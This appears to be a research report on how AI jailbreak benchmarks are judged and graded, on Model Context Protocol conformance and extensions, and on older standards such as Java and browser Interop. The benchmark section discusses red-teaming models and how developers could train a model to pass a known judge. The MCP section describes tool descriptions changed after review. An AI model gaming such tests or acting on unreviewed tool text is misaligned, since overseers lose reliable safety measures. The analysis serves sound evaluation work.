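An earlier version of the benchmark, 0.5, measured a gap of 19.8 points, but the two versions used different models, requests, jailbreak methods and judges. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop to 7.57 as progress in safety.

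### How far to trust the judge and the grades

The team used 859 human-labelled responses to choose and check the judge. Nine reviewers each labelled the same 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability of 0.88), but less well on the two scales (0.54 and 0.63). A single reviewer labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the responses labelled unsafe and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. The team preferred false alarms to missed failures, and it admits that the error rates are above its target.

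Readers can't use these error rates to correct the scores. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would give a perfectly safe model a failure rate of at least 37.9%, but the benchmark's averages are 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark, perhaps because more of the responses were plain refusals. Nobody has published the judge's error rates on the benchmark, overall or for each model. In the governments' joint exercise, judge errors also varied a lot between sets of responses.

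MLCommons tries to avoid this problem by grading each model relative to a reference model. The reference is the model that performed second-best on plain requests among the smaller models. The last column of the table shows what the grades would mean if the reference model failed 20% of the time.

| Grade | Rule for the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
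| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | At most 10% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Between 10% and 30% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times the reference rate | From 30% to less than 60% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 60% or more |

Grading against a reference model is meant to partly cancel out errors common to all models, but false alarms don't cancel in a ratio. Suppose the reference model truly fails 10% of the time and another model 2%, which should get the second model a Very Good. If the judge catches every failure but also flags 10% of safe responses, the measured rates will be 19% and 11.8%. The second model's rate is now 0.62 times the reference rate, so it gets only a Good. The best grade is even harder to get, because one flagged response among the 264 plain requests already gives a rate of 0.38%.

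The team discloses several other weaknesses. It used one of the tested models to create some of the altered requests. This may have made that model look worse, but the team calculated that it didn't change the grade. The team also dropped one jailbreak method because the judge couldn't handle the results. The benchmark covers only single text exchanges, so it leaves out long conversations and agents, whose scaffolds would also affect the score.

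The benchmark includes none of the leading companies' closed models, which is its biggest gap for anyone comparing those companies. MLCommons left these models out because their developers might retain the secret requests and because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. It plans to add them later. Until then, no one can use the benchmark to check OpenAI's claim about Astra.

Other organisations have published their own measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, so that a model can't come first by refusing everything. NVIDIA and Microsoft helped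 with that index's list of risks, and their employees also co-wrote the MLCommons benchmark. Each measure is reasonable, but a company can now quote whichever one makes its model look best.

None of these rates reflects how bad a failure is. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale would consider how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Two models that each fail 5% of the time could then get different ratings if only one gives away something dangerous.

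### Closed and open divisions

MLCommons has more experience with MLPerf, its family of benchmarks for how fast computers train and run AI models. The rules of MLPerf's closed division, as AIwire (2025) explains, fix the exact model version, the input data, how companies prepare the data and the accuracy they must reach. Companies can then compete only on their hardware and software. In the open division, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, they may use a different model or retrain the standard one.

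MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* set rules for using these labels. Anyone who compares results must state differences in version and division in the main text, table or figure. Anyone who compares an open result with a closed one must also list the ways the open result would not have qualified as closed. Companies must mark a result as "unverified" if MLCommons has not reviewed it. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra would probably have broken rules like these, because it explained a change of scaffold only in a footnote.

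MLCommons can enforce the rules because it owns the MLPerf trademark. After MLCommons reports a violation, the company has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also bar the company from submitting results, or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. A review committee oversees publication, and MLCommons has rules on compliance tests and on the source code companies must supply so others can replicate their results.

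Companies still try to blur the distinction between the open and closed divisions. AMD, a chipmaker, wrote that some of its open results had "fully satisfied all the same rules" as closed ones. If so, readers will wonder why AMD didn't enter them in the closed division, where reviewers would have checked this.

Two divisions would suit misuse tests as well. A closed division could hold the requests, the attempts and the judge constant, much as the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark does, to rank models fairly. In an open division, skilled testers could use any method and report how much time and money they needed. As with scaffolds, a regulator would care more about the open result.

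### The price of secret tests

MLPerf can publish its tasks because a company that prepares for them still has to build a fast computer. A misuse test is easier to spoil, because a developer that knows the requests can train its model to refuse exactly those while still answering similar ones. A developer that knows the judge can train its model to write responses that the judge passes. MLCommons therefore hides both, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) notes that no model gets advance access to AILuminate's test prompts or judge.

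Publishing jailbreaks could also help people misuse AI, and developers can't recall an open model to fix it. Maple and colleagues treated every publication decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm. They withheld each model's results by category for a different reason. They thought results this sensitive shouldn't be published without margins of error, and they couldn't yet calculate margins that included the judge's mistakes.

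The drawback of a secret benchmark is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Because the 160 requests were public, Chouldechova and colleagues could show that many "harmful" ones were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues discovered the useless translations by reading the responses. If a secret benchmark had either fault, its published scores would look normal. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made a similar complaint about tests by governments and private evaluators, including a UK report that gave results for five models without naming them.

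MLCommons keeps full records and lets approved auditors and researchers see them. One of its member organisations has already reviewed the jailbreak methods. That helps, but a non-member auditor would be more convincing, since members' own models may be in the test. For example, one of the benchmark's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but the public cannot check.

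The benchmark's 264 requests come from AILuminate's public practice set, so developers may already have trained their models on the plain versions. MLCommons plans to switch to AILuminate's hidden set. It could then run both sets and publish both scores. A model that did much better on the public requests than on equally difficult hidden ones would probably have been trained on the public ones.

Even when the requests are unsafe to publish, an evaluator can safely publish the number of requests and attempts, the definition of a failure, and the judge's error rates for each model, measured against human labels. A reader could then correct a score for false alarms or see that two companies had allowed different numbers of attempts, while an attacker would learn almost nothing.

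## The Model Context Protocol: optional clauses and vendor extensions

A test of a communication protocol, unlike a misuse test, can safely be public because developers prepare for it by writing software that follows the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools, has public rules and a public conformance suite, but its implementations differ widely.

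### One tool call, step by step

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. The AI application that uses these tools is the host, and it contains a small component, called a client, for each server. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that people also use "client" loosely for the whole application.

Suppose a user asks an AI application about otters, and the application has access to a server with a search tool. The example comes from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's post on the draft of its July 2026 version. In that version, a typical exchange goes like this:

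1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model reads the list, picks the search tool and fills in "otters" as the search term.
3. The client sends the server a numbered request with the tool's name and the search term. The request also contains the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports.
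4. The server runs the search and returns the result, or an error, under the same number.
5. The application adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model answers the user.

Earlier versions of the protocol required the client and server to begin by agreeing on a protocol version and a set of features. The server then issued a session ID, which the client included in every later request. If the server ran on several machines, they had to share session records, and each client had to keep using the machine it started with. Each request now contains all the information needed to answer it, so any machine can respond.

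Sometimes a server needs to ask the user a question while handling a request, such as whether to delete three files. It replies that it needs an answer, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. Earlier versions of the protocol recommended that servers ask such questions only while working on a request, and the July version requires it.

### Who runs the protocol

Anthropic created the protocol, and the Agentic AI Foundation now looks after it. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anyone can propose a change in writing, and a group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it.

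Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July release as the fifth version of the specification. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes statements of support from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare. It reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits.

Software development kits (SDKs) are libraries of ready-made code that handle the protocol's messages for developers. The project has official SDKs for ten programming languages. Developers may write their own code instead, but any rule that a popular SDK leaves out is likely to be missing from thousands of products.

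### 275 clauses and ten software kits

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 version of the specification. Only 59 (21.5%) are requirements that always apply. Another 78 are requirements that apply only under some condition, such as when people reach the server over the internet. The remaining 138 are not mandatory and use words such as SHOULD and MAY.

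The researchers then checked all ten official kits against all 275 clauses, for a total of 2,750 checks. Their tool picked out the relevant code in each kit, and a language model judged whether that code implemented the clause. The tool reported 1,270 gaps. The table lists these results beside the tiers from Model Context Protocol's *SDKs*, which grades the kits from 1 (fully supported) to 3 (experimental).

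| Kit | Tier before July 2026 | Clauses not implemented | Of these, unconditional requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 80 | 18 |
| TypeScript | 1 | 82 | 20 |
| Python | 1 | 93 | 17 |
| C# | 1 | 98 | 22 |
| Java | 2 | 106 | 24 |
| Rust | 2 | 116 | 26 |
| Kotlin | 3 | 147 | 36 |
| Ruby | 3 | 167 | 35 |
| Swift | 3 | 170 | 35 |
| PHP | 3 | 211 | 42 |

The total is probably slightly too high, because the tool found that the PHP kit implemented 73 clauses, which leaves 202 unimplemented, not 211. Yang and colleagues give 202 in their text.

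To see how often the tool was wrong, three experts reviewed 20 reported gaps and 20 reported successes for each kit. Of the 200 reported gaps, 172 were real, a precision of 86%. Of the 200 clauses that the tool had passed, 27 were missing. Applying each kit's error rates to its full results barely changes the total number of gaps, at about 1,290, but it changes the counts for individual kits a lot. Python's precision was only 65%, so its count falls from 93 to about 70, while Swift's rises from 170 to about 200. These corrections are rough because the samples had only 20 items each. Still, the tiers and the gap counts rank the kits in broadly the same order, which is some reason to trust both.

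The ten kits missed unconditional requirements about as often as they missed other clauses. There are 59 unconditional requirements, or 590 across the ten kits, and the kits missed 275 of these (by coincidence, the same as the number of clauses), or about 47%. For all the other clauses, they missed 995 out of 2,160, or 46%. Yang and colleagues blame the gaps mainly on the protocol's many optional clauses. They say that most of the missing clauses are optional or conditional, while developers mostly respect the core requirements. But most of the protocol's clauses are optional or conditional, so these would make up most of the gaps even if developers missed every type of clause at the same rate.

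The kits therefore seem to have skipped mandatory clauses about as often as optional ones. Some of the mandatory gaps may be false alarms, and some requirements may apply to the finished application instead of the kit. But if optional wording were the main cause of the gaps, optional clauses should have been skipped clearly more often. Changing SHOULD to MUST would probably not close many gaps unless somebody also tested for them.

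### The notice that tools have changed

Under one optional clause, a server that has declared that it sends notices of changes to its tools SHOULD notify the client when its list of tools changes. Yang and colleagues found that the TypeScript kit sent this notice automatically. The Python kit had a function for sending it, but adding a tool did not trigger the function.

This matters for safety because a model decides what to do partly by reading the tools' descriptions. Suppose a company reviews and approves a server's tools, and the server's operator later rewrites one of the descriptions. The operator could say that the server follows MCP whether it uses the TypeScript kit or the Python kit. With the TypeScript kit, the change would trigger a new review in an application that relies on the notice, but with the Python kit, the application might keep using the old approval even though nobody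 had reviewed the new description.

Yang and colleagues attribute the weak wording to the variety of AI agents. A server whose tools never change has no need to send notices of changes, and an unconditional requirement would make its developer write pointless code. However, the clause applies only to servers that have declared the feature. A MUST would have added no work for the developer of a server with unchanging tools, and it would have let applications rely on the declaration.

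Even if the notice were a MUST, a dishonest operator could still withhold it. An application can check for changes itself by fetching the tool list again and comparing it with the approved one. The July version makes this easier because each tool list now comes with a time limit, after which the client should treat it as out of date.

The tool labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 gaps as possible security risks, which is too many for the label to help anyone set priorities. The 26 reports that the researchers submitted to maintainers by hand are better evidence. Maintainers accepted 20 and gave five of those high priority, including one about a mandatory rule on login credentials.

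### How extensions work

Before 2026, developers who wanted extra features often put their own data into a general-purpose message field and hoped the receiving program would understand it. According to Arcade, a company that sells MCP products, nobody labelled these additions, so other developers often did not know they existed.

Alexander (2025), in *Extensions*, proposed the system that replaced this. Every extension has an identifier with a prefix and a name, such as "io.modelcontextprotocol/ui". The prefix is an internet domain written backwards, so a company that owns example.com would use "com.example". The project reserves its own prefix for official extensions. Prefixes prevent two companies from using the same identifier for different features, but companies can still build the same feature under different names.

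The client lists the extensions it supports in each request, and the server lists those it supports when a client queries its capabilities. They use an extension only if both support it. If only one does, that side must either fall back on the core protocol or reject the request with an error. For example, a server that normally returns an interactive chart should send readable text to an application that can't display the chart.

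Alexander's proposal distinguished official extensions, which core maintainers approve, from experimental ones, which the project's working groups develop. Outsiders can publish unofficial extensions without asking anyone. Software development kits may leave out any extension, including official ones, and must keep any extension they support off until a developer turns it on.

The project has since made official status harder to reach. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes three stages called Experimental, Beta and Stable. An extension normally needs a working version in an official kit before the maintainers will consider it for Beta. To become Stable, it needs a conformance test and two independent implementations that work together, one on the client side and one on the server side. Two implementations are a weak test of compatibility, since they show only that one client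 works with one server.

The project released its first official extension, MCP Apps, in January 2026. The extension lets a server supply a small interactive page, such as a form or dashboard, that appears inside the conversation. The application runs the page in isolation and can inspect its template beforehand. Anything the user does on the page goes through the same consent checks as an ordinary tool call.

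### What the July release took out of the core

The July release moved Tasks out of the core and into an extension. Tasks lets a server start a long job, give the client a reference to it and report on its progress later. The feature had been in the core as an experiment since November 2025, and use in real products showed that it needed a redesign. Anyone who built on the old design has to switch to the new one.

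The maintainers also deprecated three core features. Roots lets an application tell a server which files and folders to work with, Sampling lets a server request text from the application's model, and Logging lets a server send the application records of its activity. All three will work for at least another year, but new products shouldn't adopt them. They haven't become extensions, and developers are to use other means, such as calling an AI company's own interface instead of Sampling.

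Many servers have been slow to adopt the July version. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) tracked 1,000 servers from the official registry between October and November 2026. Most of those whose version it could determine still showed signs of only the old protocol. An application that supported only the July version would therefore fail to connect to many servers that are correctly described as supporting MCP.

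### Which applications support which extensions

MCP Apps has spread much further than the other early extensions. Before the July release, the Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* covered 11 applications and three extensions.

| Extension | What it adds | Applications that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Apps | Interactive pages inside the conversation | All 11: Claude on the web, Claude Desktop, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Cursor, Goose, Postman, MCPJam, Archestra.AI and PostHog Code |
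| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Central control by an employer over which servers staff can use | Archestra.AI |
| OAuth Client Credentials | Login by a program with no person present | None |

Volunteers maintain the list, so an application without a tick might still support the extension. The empty row is also less surprising given that people are normally present when they use a chat application. But a company that wanted central control over its employees' access would have learned little from knowing that a product supported MCP, or even extensions.

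An extension can have optional parts and competing versions of its own. One example in the current Model Context Protocol table is Events, a newer extension that tells an application when something happens in another system. Servers can deliver events in three ways, and some applications support only one or two. Most of the listed implementations follow a draft that predates the final text.

### A small core or a fragmented protocol

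The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the core as the minimum that clients and servers need to work together. Developers can test new ideas as extensions without disrupting working products, and popular extensions can later move into the core. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that a large core forced developers to understand and maintain functions that many of them never needed.

Arcade worries that this will lead to fragmentation. It gives the example of a developer who builds a tool for drafting emails. The tool uses MCP Apps to show the draft, so the user can check the recipient and the text before sending. This works in Claude, but then a user of another application, which doesn't support the extension, complains that there is no preview. The developer has to write a second version of the feature and keep track of which applications need it.

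Arcade also expected popular applications to start promoting their own extensions within six months. If Anthropic and Cursor each published an extension for remembering facts about users, a developer who wanted to reach both companies' users would have to support both extensions. The official rules allow this, since Alexander's proposal leaves extension developers free to build competing ones.

Arcade has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells a gateway between applications and servers that works out which extensions each one supports, so it gains customers if developers find the differences hard to manage. The email example is still realistic, and the official rules don't require applications to support any extension.

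One of Arcade's complaints is out of date. It warned that after its first approval, an official extension could change every day in ways that broke existing products. Under the newer rules, changes to a Stable extension take effect only with a new version of the core protocol. Changes to Beta extensions can still break existing products, though these are supposed to be rare and announced in advance.

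Moving Tasks out of the core also reduced compatibility less than it might seem, because kits did not have to support it when it was an experimental part of the core either. Applications could also leave out Roots and Sampling. A larger core would have given developers more features to read about without guaranteeing that any particular application had them.

Unlike the old private additions, extensions have the clear advantage of letting software detect a difference and respond to it, though the user usually can't. In the email example, the server can detect that the application can't show a preview, but the user finds out only when the preview fails to appear. If the preview is meant to prevent a harmful mistake, the server should not simply send the email without it. It could request confirmation through the core protocol, but applications may leave out that feature too. If neither method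 is available, the safest choice is to save the draft and refuse to send it.

Features that never become extensions are probably the greater threat to compatibility. The maintainers acknowledge that some applications have proprietary features, such as their own systems for displaying pages, that use MCP underneath. They want to help the companies that make these applications switch to extensions. Until those companies switch, a server may have no standard way to detect such a feature.

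### The conformance suite

The project addresses differences among kits mainly through a conformance suite. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a kit to pass 100% of the applicable tests for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, with no minimum for Tier 3. Tier 1 kits must also implement every non-experimental feature of the core, including those that the specification leaves optional.

The score leaves out extensions, experimental features and tests whose meaning is in dispute. It also covers only the rules that have a test. A newer Model Context Protocol rule addresses this by requiring a test before any change to the protocol's visible behaviour becomes final. The person responsible for the change must list every MUST and SHOULD in it and, for each one, name the test that covers it or explain why there is none.

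The rule exists because different developers were turning the same English text into different code. Tests written later sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant kits disagreed. A sample implementation in TypeScript doesn't settle such a disagreement for a Rust developer, because it is only one reading of the text, whereas a test gives both developers the same target. If a test contradicts the specification, the test has to change.

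But the rule does not apply to older parts of the protocol, and a kit that fails a test for a SHOULD clause gets only a warning. A kit that never sent the notice about changed tools could therefore score 100%.

The official PHP kit shows why one overall percentage would mislead. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an August 2026 audit, the kit passed all 67 tests for building servers but only 10 of the 50 for building clients. Nearly all the failures involved logging in. The combined rate would be 66%, even though developers could rely on the kit to build a server but not an application that needed to log in to servers.

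In late August, the official test suite was also still an alpha version (an early release for testing), according to *Conformance evidence*, a software project's log of test results.

### Testing finished servers

A server built with a good kit can still be faulty. In April, Dreyer (2026) presented an analysis of 41,924 MCP servers in *Rules Are Not Suggestions*. Only 6% passed every check, 9% failed one, and 85% failed two or more. Dreyer was one of the first engineers at Arcade, which sells server hosting and evaluation as well as its gateway. The company therefore benefits if customers think most servers are faulty.

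There are two other reasons to read the 85% with care. First, the more checks there are, the fewer servers will pass them all. A server with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks would pass all of them only 12% of the time. Second, one of the most common failures, at 67%, involved a page that tells clients where to log in. Dreyer's slides mark this page as a SHOULD, but also show that it became a MUST in November 2025. A server built for the June 2025 version could lack the page and still conform to it.

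The more specific results are harder to dismiss. More than 80% of servers failed a mandatory check on where a request comes from. About 20% of the 218,410 tools had an empty or incomplete description of their inputs, so a model has to generate those inputs without a full specification. Dreyer traces many of these cases to the kits. When a developer doesn't state what type of input a tool needs, the Python kit defaults to text without warning. The TypeScript kit silently drops one kind of input description.

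An easy remedy may be for software frameworks to reject incomplete descriptions. Developers built 73% of the servers with just three frameworks, so changing those three would improve most new servers without their developers having to read the specification. Dreyer also wants registries to run the conformance suite before they list a server, and applications to refuse servers that break mandatory rules. He argues that developers currently face no consequences for breaking them.

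In April, Dreyer criticised the suite for covering only about four scenarios and for testing logins only on the client side. By August, the audit of the PHP kit used 117 tests. A scenario may not be the same unit as a test, but the suite has probably grown a lot.

### The OpenID interoperability test

Two products can each pass a conformance suite and still fail to work together if the suite doesn't test the point on which they differ. An interoperability test connects real products from different companies to find such failures. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in, has organised one for MCP. The results are due at a conference between 7 and 9 December 2026.

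The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* sets out the rules for a test of how an application identifies itself, how it gets permission to use a server, and the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension. Companies test their products against each other's and report what worked. The foundation accepts a set of reports only if they do not contradict each other.

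A company counts as a successful participant if it has at least one tick in its summary table. It gets a tick for a feature if any partner confirms it, even if the feature failed with five others. An application that can identify itself properly but doesn't support the extension can therefore count as successful, just like one that passes every test. An empty box can mean either that a test failed or that nobody could run it.

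The low bar makes some sense for a first event, since companies might stay away if they risked a public failure. The foundation also plans to publish the accepted reports and the number of partners each company tested with. A buyer should look there for the feature and partner product they need rather than rely on the word "successful".

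## Java, web browsers and Kubernetes: how older software standards handled vendor extensions

Arcade worries that vendor extensions will fragment MCP, and older software standards faced a similar problem. Companies added their own features to the Java programming language, to the languages of web pages and to Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many computers. Sun Microsystems, which created Java, sued Microsoft over its version of Java. Browser makers labelled their additions, found that the labels caused new problems, and later built a shared set of tests. The owner of the Kubernetes name lets companies add features as long as the common part still passes its tests.

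### Java: a licence with tests attached

Sun designed Java so that the same program could run on any operating system. Microsoft made much of its money from Windows, so it had reason to prefer programs that ran best on it. In March 1996, the two companies signed a licence that let Microsoft use and modify Java, with few limits, for $3.75 million a year.

Microsoft's licence allowed it to ship only compatible versions of Java, according to a later federal appeals court opinion (Schroeder, 1999). Whenever Sun made a significant upgrade, Microsoft had six months to catch up. Sun had written a set of mostly automated tests for compatibility, and it owned a "Java Compatible" logo.

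Microsoft's version of Java added two keywords and three instructions for the compiler that let programmers use some Windows features, so a program written with Microsoft's tools might not run elsewhere. It also left out the Java Native Interface, Sun's method of connecting a Java program to code written for one operating system, so a program written for Sun's Java might not run on Microsoft's. Quimbee's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*, a summary of the case for law students, describes the incompatibilities as intentional and strategic.

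Sun sued Microsoft in October 1997. According to the district court's 1998 opinion, reproduced by vLex, Sun claimed that Internet Explorer 4.0, Windows 98 and Microsoft's Java programming tools all failed Sun's Java compatibility tests.

Microsoft replied that its compiler had a mode that switched the additions off, as the licence required. The appeals court found considerable evidence for Sun's view. The licence said that a compiler must have the mode, but not that any compiler with the mode was acceptable. Sun's specification also contained a complete list of Java's keywords and reserved only two more words for later, so it did not allow for Microsoft's keywords.

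Microsoft also objected that the Java Native Interface had not existed when it signed the licence. The appeals court accepted a reading of the contract that let Sun add to what Microsoft had to support.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1998 | The district court barred Microsoft from using the "Java Compatible" logo on products that failed Sun's tests. Microsoft did not appeal |
| November 1998 | The district court ordered Microsoft to support the Java Native Interface, switch its additions off by default and add no more of them |
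| August 1999 | The appeals court cancelled the November order and sent the case back |
| January 2000 | The district court refused to restore the order on copyright grounds, but restored an order based on unfair competition |
| May 2000 | The district court in effect dismissed Sun's copyright claims |
| January 2001 | Sun and Microsoft settled |

The appeals court thought Sun was likely to prove that Microsoft had broken the licence. It still cancelled the November order, because the lower court had not decided whether the compatibility terms limited what Microsoft was licensed to do or were separate promises. If they limited the licence, an incompatible version infringed Sun's copyright, and the courts would presume that Sun was suffering irreparable harm. That would make it much easier to stop Microsoft from shipping its products while the case continued. Otherwise, Microsoft had only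 broken a contract, and Sun would have to prove the harm.

Sun lost this argument in May, when a court ruled against its copyright claims (Boulton, 2000, *Microsoft Wins Latest Java Skirmish*). According to Directions on Microsoft (2000), a milder order survived, requiring Microsoft to support some features of Sun's Java and to warn developers when they used Microsoft's own features. Microsoft said it was already doing so.

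Microsoft paid Sun $20 million in the settlement, slightly more than five years of licence fees ($18.75 million), and the licence ended two months early. Microsoft (2001) announced that it could keep shipping its current products for seven years. Pinsent Masons' *Sun and Microsoft settle their dispute over Java* adds that these products contained an outdated version of Java, and that the court would permanently bar Microsoft from using the logo.

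### What Sun's control of the name achieved

Because Sun controlled the Java logo, it was able to get a court order within six months of suing, and the logo kept its meaning. But Microsoft could evidently do without the logo. It said in 2001 that it had not used the logo since 1998, and it had kept shipping its own version of Java in the meantime.

Microsoft had its own logo, "Designed for Windows". Sun complained that software companies could use the logo only if they used Microsoft's version of the program that runs Java. The contracts didn't forbid them to use Sun's version too, but the appeals court reasoned that nobody would use both because they were incompatible. A company that sold Windows software probably cared more about Microsoft's logo than Sun's.

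Observers at the time doubted that Sun had won much. Webster (2001), in *Internet Week*, quoted the view that the settlement ended any hope of writing software once and running it anywhere. Directions on Microsoft's *Java Suit Settled* (2001) concluded that the settlement vindicated Microsoft's tactics. Java survived as a language, but Sun had wanted every Windows computer to come with an up-to-date, compatible version, and the settlement didn't give it that.

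Sun's control also made Java less open. Sun wrote the specification and the tests, owned the name and sold computers that competed with Windows machines. It could add a feature such as the Java Native Interface and require Microsoft to support it within six months, although Microsoft had no vote. The November 1998 order barred Microsoft from adding more keywords, even if programmers found them useful.

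In Redmond Magazine's *SunMicrosoft Rivalry Heats Up With Java Settlement* (2001), a Microsoft spokesman complained of "Sun's stranglehold on Java". Microsoft was not a neutral judge of openness, but it had a point, because when one competitor writes the tests for the others, they can't be sure whether a new test is meant to protect compatibility or that competitor's sales.

### Browser prefixes and the "X-" problem

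Nobody can stop a company from calling its product a web browser, so browser makers used prefixes to separate experiments from standards. Mozilla put "-moz-" before the names of experimental features in Firefox, and Apple used "-webkit-" in Safari, after the engine that draws its pages. A designer who wanted rounded corners could write "-webkit-border-radius" and switch to plain "border-radius" once the standard was ready.

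Many designers never switched from the experimental "-webkit-" names to the standard ones. The browsers on iPhones and Android phones both used WebKit, so a designer could write only the WebKit name and see nothing wrong. The same page would have square corners in another browser, even if that browser could draw round ones. Users tend to blame the browser for a broken page, so rival browser makers had to support the WebKit names too. Opera began to recognise some of them in 2012, and Firefox followed in 2016.

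A prefixed feature may also never become the standard. WebKit's *The web just gets better with Interop 2024* says that Safari was the first browser to let designers style scrollbars, in 2009, using nine prefixed names. The standards group later chose a much simpler method. By 2024, Chrome and Firefox were passing all the tests for it, while Safari had the most work left to do.

Internet engineers had a similar problem with names that began with "X-", for "experimental" or "extension". *Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols* (Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham, 2012), usually cited as RFC 6648, traces the practice to a 1975 suggestion about file transfers. In 1982, an email standard ruled out "X-" in official names so that anyone could invent names with that prefix without causing a clash.

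Problems start when a standards group adopts an experimental extension under a new name. Suppose a company invents a message field called "X-Priority", and the group later adopts it as "Priority". Older programs recognize only the first name, and some new ones may recognize only the second. Developers are safest supporting both indefinitely, so "X-Priority" becomes a standard in practice. This happened with "x-gzip", a name for a compression format on the web. Under the web's standard, programs were supposed to treat it as equivalent to "gzip".

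Treating a feature's experimental and official names as interchangeable can also be dangerous. A standards group may fix a security flaw in an experimental feature before adopting it, so the official version behaves slightly differently. A program that treats the two versions as the same may bring the flaw back.

Saint-Andre and colleagues object to names that mark a feature as private or experimental, but not to such features themselves. They advise anyone creating a feature to assume it might become standard and to give it an ordinary, unused name from the start. They also advise standards groups to make names easy to register, which removes the main reason for a separate set of unofficial names.

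One suggestion for features that will almost certainly never become standard is to include the company's name or internet domain in the feature's name, much like MCP's extension identifiers. This prevents clashes, but it doesn't stop people from depending on the feature. Browser prefixes also identified the vendor, and rivals still had to copy them.

### Web Platform Tests and the Interop project

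Browser makers now rely mainly on shared tests to keep their products compatible. Web Platform Tests is a public collection of small web pages and scripts that check whether a browser does what a standard requires. In an interview by Igalia, a company that works on browsers, Brian Kardell recalled that the tests covered about 1% of the web's features in 2013. By early 2024 there were more than 1.8 million tests, and each major browser passed over 95% of them.

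The remaining failures can still cause a lot of trouble if they affect features that designers want. Since 2021, a yearly project has therefore picked a few areas for browser makers to fix at the same time. It began as Compat 2021, without the Safari or Firefox teams, and became Interop in 2022. Its members have included Apple, Bocoup, Google, Igalia, Microsoft and Mozilla.

The main result is the Interop score, the percentage of the chosen tests that all the participating browsers pass. Mozilla introduced it in 2023, alongside each browser's own score. It can be much lower than those individual scores. If four browsers each fail a different five tests out of 100, each scores 95, but the Interop score is 80. A designer who wants a page to work in all four browsers can rely only on the behavior covered by those 80 tests.

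The table shows how the scores changed. Browser makers test new features in experimental versions before adding them to the released versions most people use.

| Year | Released browsers | Experimental browsers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Each engine rose from 65–70% to over 90% | No figure |
| 2022 | Interop score ended between 83% and 87% | Each browser rose from 71–74% to 89–94% |
| 2023 | Interop score rose from 48% to between 83% and 87% | Interop score rose from 62% to 95% |
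| 2024 | Interop score rose from 46% to 95% | Each browser ended at 99% |
| 2025 | Interop score rose from 25% to 95% | Interop score rose from 29% to 97% |
| 2026 | No figure | Interop score rose from 39% to 89% by late August |

The 2021 scores come from HTTP Archive (2022), and the experimental scores for 2022 from web.dev's *Interop 2022* (2022). WebKit's *The success of Interop 2024!* gives the 2024 results and the 83–87% range for earlier years. The lower pair for 2025 comes from Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) and seems to refer to released browsers, while WebKit's *Interop 2025* counted experimental ones. The 2026 figures come from Igalia's *Tell the Interop team what web features you want to see* (2026) and are probably for experimental browsers too, since the 2025 figures it quotes are.

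Comparisons of scores from Interop, a project to make browsers more consistent, can be misleading. WebKit described 2023 as a rise from 48% to 95%, or 47 points, but the first figure was for released browsers and the second for experimental ones. web.dev's *Interop 2023 update* (2023) gives a starting score of 62% for experimental browsers, so their score rose by 33 points, which is still a big improvement.

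Scores start low each year because the project retires most of the areas that have gone well and chooses new ones. The scores therefore show progress within a year but not from one year to the next. In 2022, for example, the pass rate for a new set of units for sizing pages rose from 0% to 100% in every browser, according to Mozilla's *Interop 2022* (2023).

Mozilla warns that browsers could score well in some areas and still behave differently. For two features in the 2025 project, some tests were missing and others contradicted the standard. Tests usually contradict the standard when someone writes them to match what one browser does. A rival browser that follows the standard could then lose points. Mozilla reported the errors and delayed the features in Firefox while standards groups clarified the standard and developers improved the tests.

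Where good tests don't exist yet, the project can start an investigation. In 2022, one group collected differences in how browsers respond to a mouse, a pen or a finger, and wrote tests for some of them. The tests became part of the 2023 project, and the pass rate in that area rose from 34% to 81% that year.

The Interop score also leaves out features that browser makers disagree about. web.dev's *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027* (2026) asks for features that have a stable specification and no outstanding objection from a browser maker. One company can therefore keep a feature out of the project without lowering its own score. Microsoft (2026) wants "fewer behind-closed-doors blockers" and agrees with developers that the selection process can seem opaque. The group received over 150 proposals for 2026 and accepted 33, which it combined into 20 areas.

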